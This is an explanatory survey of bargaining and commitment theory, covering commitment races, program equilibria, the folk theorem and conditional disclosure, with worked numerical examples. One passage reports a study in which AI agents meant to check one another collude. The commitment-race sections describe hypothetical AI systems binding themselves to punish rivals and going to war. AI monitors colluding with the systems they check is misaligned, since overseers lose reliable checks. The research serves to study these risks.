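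Abreu and Pearce add that players can help or hurt each other while they wait. Two countries negotiating a trade treaty, for instance, still have to choose their trade policies in the meantime. These actions determine the disagreement point, so each player has a reason to choose one that improves its own Nash payoff. Nash analysed this in 1953 as a game in which players first choose threats and then apply the Nash solution to the resulting disagreement point. Suppose player 1 had a threat that would reduce player 2's disagreement payoff by 40 and its own by only 5, and player 2 had no threat. The disagreement point would move to (−5, −40) and the Nash solution to (67.5, 32.5), which is slightly better for player 1 than its favourite solution was without threats.

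A player can secure nearly the payoff this theory predicts for it by announcing its Nash share, refusing anything less and carrying out its threat until the other player gives in. Abreu and Pearce's result depends on several assumptions. A player that gives in must receive an enforceable contract, because otherwise the two players would have to bargain again over everything that follows. Stubborn players must also announce truthfully at the start which strategy they follow.

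*Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts* (Wolitzky, 2011) relaxed the assumption about announcements. Suppose players can't immediately tell the stubborn types apart. Then any prior over those types can be modified, without changing the total chance of stubbornness, to allow almost every efficient division that leaves both players better off than they could guarantee alone. So the agreement still depends on what players believe about types they will almost never meet, and two players who start with different beliefs may expect different agreements.

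Deliberate commitments can also lead to the Nash solution if they rarely bind. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* begins with the example of Alexis Tsipras, the Greek prime minister. In May 2015 he insisted that his government would not back down on pensions and labour issues, but in July he signed a deal that crossed almost all of its red lines. In Tatur's model, an attempted commitment binds with only a small probability, and the other side can't see whether it has. The players make slightly incompatible proposals, then almost always agree on something in between. As the probability of being bound approaches zero equally for both players, the outcome approaches the Nash solution. A player whose attempts are more likely to bind than the other's gets a larger share.

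### Why the models disagree

| Model | How a player becomes bound | What a player who isn't bound does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford, in Dutta's version | By chance, after choosing a demand | Chooses whether to back down | Some conflict in every equilibrium if q is below one half |
| Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) | By a deliberate attempt that may fail | Accepts what a committed player leaves | Both demand everything and clash with probability q² |
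| Abreu and Pearce | By nature, very rarely | Gives in whenever it likes | Nash solution with threats |
| Tatur | By a deliberate attempt that rarely works | Insists or compromises | Nash solution |

A low chance of being bound is not enough to select the Nash solution. The chance can also be low in Crawford's model, and as it approaches zero the players end up with whatever compromise the model assigns when both back down. As Tatur notes, the models of Crawford and of Ellingsen and Miettinen take that compromise as given, so they can explain conflict but can't predict which division is likely. In Tatur's model the compromise depends on the two proposals, so the players can bargain over it.

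The models also differ in whether a greedy demand puts a player at a disadvantage. In the 2008 model, a flexible player gives way to a demand for everything as readily as to a moderate one. In Abreu and Pearce's model, a greedy player offers its opponent so little that the opponent loses little by waiting, so the greedy player loses the contest. This happens only because ordinary players remain free to give in. If both players have irrevocably committed to demands of 66.7 and 42.9, they will never agree, however long they wait.

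### The commitment race

These models fix when the players can commit. If the players can choose when to commit, each wants to go first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about conflict between advanced AI systems, calls this a commitment race, in which each player gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to.

In Kokotajlo's account, each player also has a reason not to think too carefully about the other, because a player that works out what the other will insist on does best to adjust to it. Both are therefore tempted to commit while they still know very little, when they are most likely to choose badly. Kokotajlo limits the problem to agents he calls consequentialists, who would respond to an existing commitment by doing whatever is best for them given it.

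Some decision theorists think that updateless agents can escape the race to commit first. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its information, even when that information would now favour another act. Suppose an updateless player 1 learns that player 2 has bound itself to 42.9. Player 1 would get 42.9 by giving in and nothing by refusing. But a policy of always giving in would encourage player 2 to make this commitment, so player 1 may have judged beforehand that refusing was the better policy. If player 2 foresees the refusal, it gains nothing by committing early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed a related decision theory, adds that such an agent never needs to avoid information, since learning a fact doesn't oblige it to react in a way that its earlier self would regret.

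*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* accepts part of this. If agents can be updateless and prove it to each other, they may avoid careless commitments, such as a demand that clashes with the other's only because the agent overlooked an impartial solution. But two updateless agents may both refuse to let their demands depend on the other's. Their choices are then independent, so they are back in simultaneous Chicken. Player 1 should insist on 66.7 if its prior probability that player 2 will yield is above 9/14, and player 2 should insist on 42.9 if its prior probability that player 1 will yield is above 7/9. They may not have the same prior. Evidence that a prior is mistaken doesn't help, because each agent has decided in advance not to act on it.

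Martín Soto similarly argues that an agent that lets its choice depend on the other's can avoid some clashes but becomes easier to exploit, and that how much it should do so depends on whom it expects to meet. He doubts that intelligence alone will solve this tradeoff. A Go program that keeps improving will eventually beat any human, but it doesn't get any better at beating an equally improved copy of itself.

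### Refusing to reward greedy demands

Yudkowsky answers that a sensible agent wouldn't reward an unfair commitment. If someone demands $6 out of $10 and he considers $5 fair, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the other person gets slightly less than $5 on average. In the running example, a player 2 who considers equal gains fair would yield to a demand for 66.7 with a probability slightly below 9/14. This is the threshold from before, above which player 1 gains by insisting. A player 1 that knows about this policy should ask for 42.9.

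The policy works if player 1 knows about it and adjusts. If player 1 has already committed to 66.7, then more than a third of the time both players get nothing. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* asks why player 2 should be confident that player 1 will adjust, when player 2 itself refuses to adjust for fear of exploitation. Player 1 may have reasoned the same way.

The policy would also work if all capable agents arrived at it, along with the same idea of fairness. But agents can share a decision theory and still differ in their priors, in how they model the situation and in which evidence they notice. They also can't simply converge on the most effective way of bargaining, because that depends on which other bargainers they expect to face. Yudkowsky meant to describe properties that a solution should have, and he has granted that there is a structural problem here that he doesn't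 know how to resolve.

Kokotajlo takes the problem seriously but is fairly optimistic. An agent that expects to meet only consequentialists has a strong incentive to bully them. That incentive reverses if many of the agents it might meet refuse to be exploited, because aggressive commitments then lead to harmful fights. Agents may also have learned norms against exploitation from their history, as people have. And an agent can put off thinking about its rivals' commitments until it has found a good bargaining policy. Kokotajlo concedes that an agent that never gives in can still be badly harmed by one that has already committed to fight, even though the aggressor gains nothing.

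This is a good argument against demanding 99, which no theory of fairness in the running example supports. It is less useful for choosing between 66.7 and 42.9, because each player can regard the other's demand as exploitative. If more than 5/14 of the agents player 1 might meet stand firm on 42.9, player 1 should give up on 66.7. Similarly, if more than 2/9 of the agents player 2 might meet stand firm on 66.7, player 2 should settle for 33.3. Resistance to exploitation protects whichever demand already has enough firm supporters, whether or not it is the fairer one.

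## Making a commitment depend on the other side's commitment

Conditional commitments can avoid the clashes that fixed demands cause, but in a bargaining problem each player still has to decide which of the other side's commitments to match.

### Avoiding circular conditions

Two conditional commitments can contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that both advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each price would have to be $50 below the other, which is impossible. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, give a similar example about holidays. If one person will go if and only if the other goes, and the other will go if and only if the first stays at home, no pair of choices satisfies both rules. If each will go if and only if the other goes, both could go or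 both could stay, and the rules don't determine which.

These rules fail because each depends on the action that the other rule is supposed to produce. Bastianello and Ismail treat such cases as disagreements and give everyone the worst payoff in the game. Kalai and colleagues make each rule depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the other side's action. For example, a newspaper could require every advertisement to state a posted price and a rule for responding to the competitor's posted price. If both shops post $500 and promise to undercut the other's posted price by $50, both sell at $450.

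People can make such commitments by choosing who represents them. In another of their examples, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each can hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. Whatever one spouse does, the other can do no better than to hire a flexible lawyer, so both hire one and the lawyers cooperate. The lawyers only need to know each other's type, which doesn't depend on what either of them does later.

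### Programs that read each other

In a program game, the commitments are programs that read each other's source code. In 1984 the economist Preston McAfee described a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, so each player gets 2. If player 1 submits a different program, player 2's program defects and player 1 gets at most 1. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to submit McAfee's program, even though they meet only once. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* for an equilibrium in the choice of programs.

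McAfee's program avoids circularity by comparing its text with the other program's, instead of predicting what the other program will do. But this makes it fragile: Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that if someone in a different community writes a slightly different version, the two versions defect against each other.

Researchers have found more robust programs, such as FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that two FairBots seem to face an infinite regress, in which each waits to prove something about the other. Löb's theorem removes the regress. By this theorem, if a suitable formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate,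 each would find it, and both would cooperate. The system can verify this reasoning, so it can prove that both cooperate, and each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

Proving things about an opponent may be impractical if it is a large neural network, so Cooper and colleagues study programs that simulate their opponents instead. In an earlier version by Caspar Oesterheld, the program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 10%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its action. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends when one of them cooperates outright, after about ten steps on average, and both programs then cooperate. A player that always defects against this program gets 3 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

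These programs would help two developers who both want the Nash solution but implement it in different code. They don't resolve disagreements about which solution to use.

### The folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues prove that conditional commitments can support almost any agreement between two players. The agreement's payoffs must be feasible and give each player at least what it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. A single game in which the players choose commitments has an equilibrium for every such pair of payoffs. Game theorists call such a result a folk theorem, after an older one about repeated games.

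In this game, each commitment has three parts: a target, which is an outcome or a lottery over outcomes; a number between 0 and 1; and a fallback move. If both players name the same target, their commitments carry it out. Otherwise, both players make their fallback moves.

Suppose the target is the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement in the running example, which gives the players a 5/6 chance of the 60–40 deal. Each player picks a random number between 0 and 1, and the draw is the fractional part of their sum. They get the 60–40 deal if the draw is below 5/6. For example, if they pick 0.7 and 0.4, the sum is 1.1 and the draw is 0.1, so they get the deal. Neither player can rig the lottery, because if one player's number is random, the draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 whatever the other player picks.

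Each player punishes the other for naming a different target by making a fallback demand, which is 100 for player 1 and 50 for player 2. If player 1 names Kalai–Smorodinsky and player 2 names the egalitarian agreement, player 1 demands 100 and player 2 gets nothing. Player 2 would do better to name Kalai–Smorodinsky too and get 33.3. The same argument works for any other target that gives both players at least 0, the most either can guarantee itself against these punishments.

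### More agreements to choose from

The theorem has different consequences in different games:

| Game | Efficient equilibria without commitments | Efficient equilibria with conditional commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | None | (2, 2), and unequal payoffs ranging from (1, 2.5) to (2.5, 1) |
| Chicken | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | Every division of 4 between (1, 3) and (3, 1) |
| Running example, with any demand allowed | Every point on the frontier | Every point on the frontier |

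In the Prisoner's Dilemma, (2, 2) stands out among the new equilibria. In Chicken, the players can now agree that both will swerve, but each can still hold out for the equilibrium in which only the other swerves.

In the running example, conditional commitments support all three solutions and every other point on the frontier, all of which were already equilibria of the demand game. They also add wasteful equilibria, such as one in which both players name (10, 10) as their target. If player 1 names anything else, player 2 demands 50 and player 1 gets nothing. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that games between fully transparent agents can have equilibria that are much worse for everyone than those of the original game, which can make equilibrium selection very difficult.

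If player 1 names the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement and player 2 names the egalitarian one, their fallback demands of 100 and 50 are incompatible and both get nothing, as they would have with fixed demands of 66.7 and 42.9. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their construction "requires substantial coordination in order to achieve anything but minmax play", meaning mutual punishment. They suggest that players could have a default target that is quick to commit to, such as the outcome with the highest total payoff. But in the running example, every agreement from (60, 40) to (100, 0) ties for the highest total, 100. Someone would have to choose another default, and the two players would propose different ones.

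Whoever sets up this game needs to know only which moves are available, not what they are worth to the players. An outsider could therefore set it up without favouring any solution, whereas a court that imposes van Damme's or Chun's procedure favours one. But the players would then have to choose the target themselves.

### The Scheduling Game

The folk theorem describes what happens when the players are in equilibrium. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study how players can fail to reach equilibrium. In their Scheduling Game, two people's AI assistants negotiate a meeting time, and the meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot.

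| Scheduling Game | Player 2 chooses Slot 1 | Player 2 chooses Slot 2 | Player 2 chooses Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player can submit an unyielding program, which always chooses that player's favourite slot. Or it can submit a yielding program, which chooses the same slot unless the other side's code is exactly the unyielding program, in which case it gives way. These programs produce the following payoffs:

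| | Player 2's program is unyielding | Player 2's program is yielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's program is unyielding** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Player 1's program is yielding** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Two yielding programs also fail to meet, because neither finds the unyielding code that would make it give way.

Player 1 might expect player 2 to submit the yielding program, since it avoids a clash with the unyielding one and still insists on Slot 2 against everything else. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 50% chance of this and a 50% chance that player 2 is unyielding. The unyielding program then gives player 1 an average of 1.5, while the safe alternative of always choosing Slot 2 gives it 1 against either program. Player 1 should therefore be unyielding if it thinks the chance that player 2 will yield is above one third. Player 2 can reason the same way. If both players are unyielding as a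 result, their programs choose Slot 1 and Slot 2, and both players get 0.

Each program receives the other's code, but this doesn't prevent a clash, because the players chose their programs before either could see the other's, and an unyielding program ignores the code it receives. Both players would have preferred meeting in Slot 3 to clashing. DiGiovanni and colleagues then examine programs that can renegotiate after a clash.

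This failure is a *subjective equilibrium*, which consists of a program and a set of beliefs for each player. Each program maximises that player's expected payoff given the player's beliefs about the other's program. Those beliefs may be wrong, so unlike in a Nash equilibrium, neither program has to be a best reply to the other player's actual program.

This is a weak requirement, because many programs maximise a player's expected payoff under some belief. The example shows that players who maximise their expected payoffs can clash, but not that they are likely to. Still, the beliefs in it aren't far-fetched. Player 1's unyielding program and player 2's yielding program are best replies to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium. The same pair with the roles swapped is also an equilibrium, and each player in the example does its part in the one it prefers.

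The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose player 1's unyielding program always demands 66.7 and player 2's always demands 42.9. Each player's yielding program makes the same demand as their unyielding one, but yields to the other side's unyielding program. Each player can still secure the smaller amount by always asking for it, so the thresholds for being unyielding are the same as with fixed demands, 64% for player 1 and 78% for player 2.

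Player 1 can avoid the clash by submitting its yielding program, which asks for 42.9 when it reads that player 2 will never ask for less. But if player 2 expects this, its best choice is to submit that unyielding program.

### Do simpler programs or less transparency narrow the choice?

The folk theorem assumes that players can make a wide range of commitments and see each other's commitments perfectly. Real agents may have fewer commitments available or see each other's less clearly, which might leave fewer equilibria to choose from.

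The payoffs that programs can reach depend partly on whether they can randomise jointly. Tennenholtz's original folk theorem covers only payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two firms that can each enter a market. A firm gets 10 if it enters alone, 1 if both enter and 0 if it stays out. The firms average at most about 2.8 each if they randomise independently with the same probability of entry, but 5 each if a shared coin flip decides which one enters. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that simulate each other can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player more than it can guarantee itself, provided the programs share randomness. Without shared randomness, they can't reach all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

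This can affect the choice between solutions. Suppose the players in the running example must each name one of the three original deals, and get nothing if they name different ones. If they randomise independently, they will sometimes name different deals, so the only efficient outcomes they can reach are the three deals. That rules out the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian agreements, which both require a lottery, and leaves the Nash agreement and the two extremes. The result depends on which deals are on the list, since adding a fourth deal worth (66.7, 33.3) would make the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement possible again. The players can also avoid the limit by including random numbers in their commitments, as they do in the folk theorem's proof.

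Agents may also know much less about each other than their source code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each agent sees only a number that measures how much the two agents' policies differ. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. Each agent cooperates if the measured difference is no higher than a threshold its player chose. The measurement includes a random error between 0 and 1, so if both players choose a threshold of 1, the agents always cooperate. If player 1 lowers its threshold to 0.9, its own chance of cooperating falls to 80% and player 2's falls to 90%. Player 1 then gains 0.2 by defecting more often but loses 0.3 because player 2 cooperates less often.

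Every outcome the folk theorem allows can still be an equilibrium under some measure of similarity, but any one measure usually supports far fewer equilibria. The paper also studies symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other does. It proves that if the measure meets a few intuitive requirements, these games have only one Pareto-optimal equilibrium, which gives both players the same payoff.

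This selects an agreement, but only in games where the three solutions already recommend equal payoffs. The result doesn't cover Chicken, because daring raises a player's payoff by 1 if the other swerves and lowers it by 1 if the other dares. In the running example, the players' positions differ, so someone would first have to decide which policies count as similar, and that may amount to choosing a bargaining solution. If similar policies are those that give both players the same fraction of their largest possible gains, a demand for 66.7 is similar to a demand for 33.3. If similar policies are those that demand equal gains, two demands for 42.9 are similar.

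*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces programs with adjustable numbers. Each player's chance of cooperating rises with its own number and, γ times as strongly, with the other player's number. The players repeatedly adjust their own numbers to raise their own payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Near the point where both cooperate half the time, a player that raises its number gains 2γ for every 1 it loses, so learning moves towards cooperation if γ is above one half. In tests on four games, the switch occurred near the calculated threshold.

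Players who move towards cooperation won't necessarily keep cooperating. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a threshold of 3/7, Todorov and colleagues found that mutual cooperation wasn't an equilibrium when γ was 0.7, because each player could gain about 1 by deviating. They also let neural networks learn how strongly to respond to the other player, and networks that started with no response didn't reliably learn to cooperate.

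For the version of Chicken used earlier, the formula gives a threshold of 0, so any positive γ initially moves both players towards swerving and the equal payoffs of (2, 2). This happens because the players have the same payoffs, respond equally strongly to each other and start near the same point. Todorov and colleagues leave the case where players respond differently from each other to future work, so their results help little with the unequal positions in the running example.

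In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) vary how much each program knows about its opponent. They are concerned that AI agents meant to check one another might collude, which they model as cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In simulations with eight programs, those that earned more became more common. When programs could identify their opponents exactly, every simulated population reached full cooperation. With less information, full cooperation had a sharp threshold. At one level of caution, it was impossible when a program's information removed 47% of its uncertainty about its opponent, but every population reached it at 48%.

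Some of these outcomes depend on an open problem about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption about that problem, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation when programs could identify their opponents exactly. The experiments don't test the choice between efficient divisions under either assumption, because programs that cooperate with each other all get the same payoff.

Their analysis of two programs is more suggestive. DupocBot defects unless it can prove that its opponent cooperates, while CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must choose opposite actions when they play each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. When neither program finds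 a proof, the one that defects by default gets the better payoff. Two bargaining programs could likewise read each other's code perfectly and still end up with a division that depends on their defaults.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the original game in which the players don't randomise remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, because players can submit programs that ignore what they learn. This result applies to all three solutions in the demand game with three demands.

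Less transparency can remove some of the wasteful equilibria that conditional commitments add. With full transparency, the players could end up in an equilibrium at (60, 33.3), with 6.7 unclaimed, because player 1's program would respond to a higher demand from player 2 by demanding 66.7. This punishment no longer works if players can change what their programs do without the other side noticing. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are then those of the original game's equilibria without randomisation. In the demand game with three demands, these are the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian agreements, and the players still have to choose between them.

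## Committing to a procedure: agree on the facts, then apply a solution

A conditional commitment can depend on later information as well as on the other side's commitment. So an agent that wants to commit early but doesn't know much yet can commit to a procedure for working out its demand once it knows more.

*The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 essay by Kokotajlo, gives an example of how agents that commit too early can end up in conflict. Two AI systems think about game theory for a while, then bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One
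considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash solution allows, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. Many years later they meet and go to war. In the running example, this happens if player 1 believes in Kalai–Smorodinsky and player 2 in Nash, because each then asks for more than the other thinks is fair. If they held the opposite views, player 1 would ask for 60 and player 2 for 33.3, and they would have no reason to fight.

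### Clifton's proposal and Kokotajlo's doubts

In reply to the essay, Clifton suggested that agents can partly separate equilibrium selection from "thinking more", meaning improving one's model of the world and the probabilities one assigns. An agent could commit now to a procedure to use whenever it meets a bargaining partner. The two would first follow some protocol to agree on a model of their situation, using what they believe at that time. They would then apply a bargaining solution, such as Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky, to that model.

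An agent that commits to a fixed demand of 60 can't use anything it learns afterwards, so it has to choose between committing early and learning more. Committing to the procedure avoids this choice, because the procedure determines how each new fact will change the agent's demand. The agent can commit early and keep investigating the facts without reconsidering how to bargain.

Clifton conceded that the agent still has to choose which solutions to accept, and that this is an equilibrium selection problem. He also pointed out that other agents may have committed to protocols that the agent has never thought of but would accept if it saw them. He hoped that an agent could have a test for acceptable protocols flexible enough to handle this.

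Kokotajlo thought the commitment might be reasonable but had questions about the details, such as what the agent should do about a partner that is otherwise cooperative but doesn't want to agree on a model. Other commitments had looked good to him and turned out to be dangerous, so he wanted a stronger reason to think this one was safe. His essay mentions that when he first learned about updateless agents, he resolved to be one from then on. He was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself.

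Clifton then suggested a "deliberation module", a trusted part of the agent that produces and scrutinises arguments. The agent would follow its protocol unless its partner's reasons convinced the module to do something else. Kokotajlo liked this idea, provided that the module was neither a coward nor a bully. In his essay, a coward gives in to whatever incentives others create, and a bully threatens anyone who might give in. A module that only looked for the best expected outcome would be both. If player 2 announced that it had bound itself to 42.9, for example, such a module would treat the announcement as a strong reason to accept 42.9. Kokotajlo wanted the module to reason about focal points and universal principles instead.

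That would protect the agent from some pressure, but it wouldn't make two modules agree. People who defend the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions already appeal to universal principles. Clifton said he wasn't sure how to build such a commitment, but that one should at least formalise the idea and ask what it guarantees once the agents have settled the selection problem.

### What the procedure does in the running example

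Suppose the players have to bind themselves before they know whether player 1's outside offer is real. They agree that there is a 50% chance of it, and they will find out before they bargain. The disagreement point will then be either (0, 0) or (40, 0). If both commit to the same solution, their expected payoffs are the averages of its results in the two cases:

| Solution | Learn the facts, then apply the solution | Apply the solution now |
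|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 70.8, 29.2 | 70.5, 29.5 |
| Nash | 65, 35 | 60, 40 |
| Egalitarian | 56.4, 36.4 | 60, 40 |

The middle column shows that, with the procedure, neither player has to guess whether the offer is real, and they reach a deal whether or not it is. But the players still rank the solutions in opposite orders. The choice between Kalai–Smorodinsky and the egalitarian solution changes player 1's expected payoff by 14.3 and player 2's by 7.2.

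If player 1 commits to Kalai–Smorodinsky and player 2 commits to the egalitarian solution, their demands clash whatever they learn. Without the outside offer they ask for 66.7 and 42.9, and with it they ask for 74.8 and 30. Player 1 then averages 20, all from the outside offer, and player 2 gets nothing. Player 1 should take this risk if it thinks player 2 is more than 72% likely to give way, and player 2 should take it if it thinks player 1 is more than 80% likely to give way. These thresholds are a little higher than the 64% and 78% for fixed demands, but the players face the same kind of choice as before.

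The players must also choose when to apply the solution, as the right-hand column shows. They could settle immediately, using the average disagreement point of (20, 0). Under the Nash solution, player 1 would rather wait and player 2 would rather settle now. Under the egalitarian solution, both would rather settle now at (60, 40), because waiting lowers both players' average payoffs. If they wait and there is no offer, player 1 gets 17.1 less than at (60, 40) and player 2 gets only 2.9 more. If there is an offer, player 1 gets 10 more and player 2 gets 10 less.

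The players can settle now in this example because player 1 prefers 60 to an outside offer worth 40. If the offer turned out to be worth 70, player 1 would walk away from a deal that gave it 60, even though (85, 15) was available. The procedure is more valuable when the facts could lead one side to reject a fixed agreement.

### When only one player knows the facts

So far, both players have learned whether the offer is real. Suppose instead that only player 1 finds out and can't prove it. If the players have committed to the Nash solution, player 1 gains 10 by falsely claiming to have an offer.

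The players can remove this temptation by letting the talks fail some of the time after player 1 claims an offer. If they fail one time in seven, a player 1 who lies gets 70 six times in seven, which averages 60, so it gains nothing by lying. A player 1 who really has the offer still prefers to say so, because it has 40 to fall back on and averages 65.7. The figures below use the lowest failure rate that keeps player 1 honest under each solution:

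| Solution | How often the talks fail after a claim | Expected payoffs without proof | Expected payoffs with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 11% | 68.9, 27.9 | 70.8, 29.2 |
| Nash | 14% | 62.9, 32.9 | 65, 35 |
| Egalitarian | 39% | 50.6, 30.6 | 56.4, 36.4 |

Honesty is hardest to induce under the egalitarian solution because player 1 gains the most by lying there. Player 2 now does better under the Nash solution than under the egalitarian one, so the players need to know who can prove what before they can tell which solution they prefer.

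In this example, they could avoid the loss by ignoring the offer and always choosing (60, 40). Buyers and sellers often can't avoid such a loss. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an item, and either could turn out to value it more, then no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy makes them trade whenever the buyer values it more. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Under the arrangement with the highest expected gains, they trade only if the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does, so they miss about 44% of the worthwhile trades and 16% of the possible gains.

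Proof often solves this problem. If player 1 has a written offer it can show, it will, so player 2 can infer from player 1's silence that there is none. Economists call this unravelling, because everyone ends up either revealing what they know or being treated as if they had.

But a player may be unable to prove one thing without revealing another. In an example from *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), two countries are on the verge of war over some territory. Country 1 proposes a division without knowing whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 could invite inspectors, but they would also learn where its defences are vulnerable, and country 1 could then launch a sneak attack.

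Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war lowers each side's payoff by 10. Country 2 wins 80% of the time if its army is strong and 20% of the time if it is weak, so it expects 70 or 10 from fighting. Country 1 can offer 70, which country 2 will always accept, or 10, which it will accept only if it is weak. Country 1 does better by offering 10 if it thinks the chance of a strong army is below 75%. A strong country 2 then goes to war, although any offer between 70 and 90 would have left both sides better off. It won't invite the inspectors either, because country 1 would respond with an offer of no more than 70 and would also know where to attack.

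### Revealing information on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with commitments that control disclosure as well as actions. Each player's commitment checks the other's. If the other's commitment is the expected one, the player reveals their private information and carries out their part of a target agreement. Otherwise, the player keeps the information secret and punishes the other player. In the war example, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to leave the vulnerable spot alone and to offer, say, 80 if the army proves strong.

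The secrecy matters for the punishment too. A player that reveals its information unconditionally may help the very player it needs to punish.

Françoise Forges had earlier proved a folk theorem for players with private information who can make conditional commitments but can't verify what the others tell them. Every equilibrium in that setting must be *incentive compatible*, meaning that no player would gain by misreporting what it knows. That requirement forced the talks to fail one time in seven. Verified disclosure removes the requirement, because Player 1 can't claim an offer it doesn't have and is punished if it refuses to reveal whether it has one.

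With the requirement gone, DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the players can reach any feasible payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each player expects at least as much as it could guarantee itself if punished, given what it knows privately. This includes every efficient agreement that meets the condition. In the running example, all three pairs of payoffs in the "with proof" column are therefore possible in equilibrium, as is using Kalai–Smorodinsky if the offer is real and the egalitarian solution if it isn't. The theorem removes the loss caused by private information but leaves the players with even more agreements to choose from. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that agents will still need to coordinate on a target, or be flexible about it, when several efficient agreements are arguably fair.

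They also describe a program that does this without requiring its partner to run identical code. It reveals its information and carries out the target if it finds that the other program does the same. Like Oesterheld's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, it skips its checks with a small probability. The programs share a random signal, so two copies skip their checks at the same time. A player could exploit those moments by submitting a different program, but by the paper's formula, the gain is at most about 2 if the highest possible payoff is 100 and the probability of skipping is 1%.

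These results require far more transparency than current institutions or AI systems have. Showing a partner one's source code might also reveal the private information stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's code but can't act on anything outside. The copies would report only the outcome of the commitments, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything that another agent had refused to disclose.

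The theorem also assumes that the players start from a common prior. Disclosure can establish that player 1 has an offer from a company, but the players may still disagree about how likely the company is to pay.

### Agreeing on a model

No document can settle a disagreement like that, so the agents have to combine their models. In *Collaborative game specification*, Clifton says that to do this an agent would need a policy for reporting its model, a set of acceptable ways to combine two models, a rule for deciding whether to accept the other agent's report, and a set of acceptable solutions to apply to the combined model. If the agents can't agree on a combined model, they do what they would have done without the procedure.

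An agent that knows which solution will follow can adjust its report in its own favour. Suppose both players honestly think the outside offer is worth 10, and the procedure averages their reports. If player 1 reports 20, the agreed value rises to 15. Player 1 then gains an extra 4.3 under the egalitarian solution and 1.0 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, but nothing under the Nash solution, because an offer worth less than 20 doesn't move the agreement from the corner at (60, 40). The choice of solution therefore affects how honestly the players will report the facts. This favours Nash here, but the advantage depends on the corner. If the offer is worth more than 20, player 1 gains as much from exaggerating it under Nash as under the egalitarian solution.

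Clifton adds a defence against exaggeration to his example of Chicken with noisy payoffs. The agents may exaggerate one payoff in their own favour before averaging their reports, but each refuses to average them if they differ by more than a cutoff. Equal exaggerations cancel out in the average, so neither agent gains from them, but they push the reports further apart and make a refusal more likely.

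The cutoff can't distinguish an agent that is lying from one whose honest estimate happens to be far off. So when agents can't verify each other's models, they will sometimes fail to agree on one, even in equilibrium. Player 1 and player 2 faced the same loss when their talks had to fail one time in seven.

Agreeing on a model doesn't make it accurate either. Clifton worries about agents that underestimate how often a warning system falsely reports a nuclear launch. They might put their weapons on a hair trigger because, according to their shared model, a launch will almost certainly never happen. He also notes that a procedure like this still faces the equilibrium and prior selection problems, since developers have to coordinate on training their agents to use it.

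### The other player's commitments are facts too

The proposal treats further thinking as learning about the world. But the world includes the other player, and an agent that keeps investigating may lose the commitment race just by learning what the other player has committed to demand. In Kokotajlo's essay, whether an agent commits "first" therefore depends on which commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, not on clock time.

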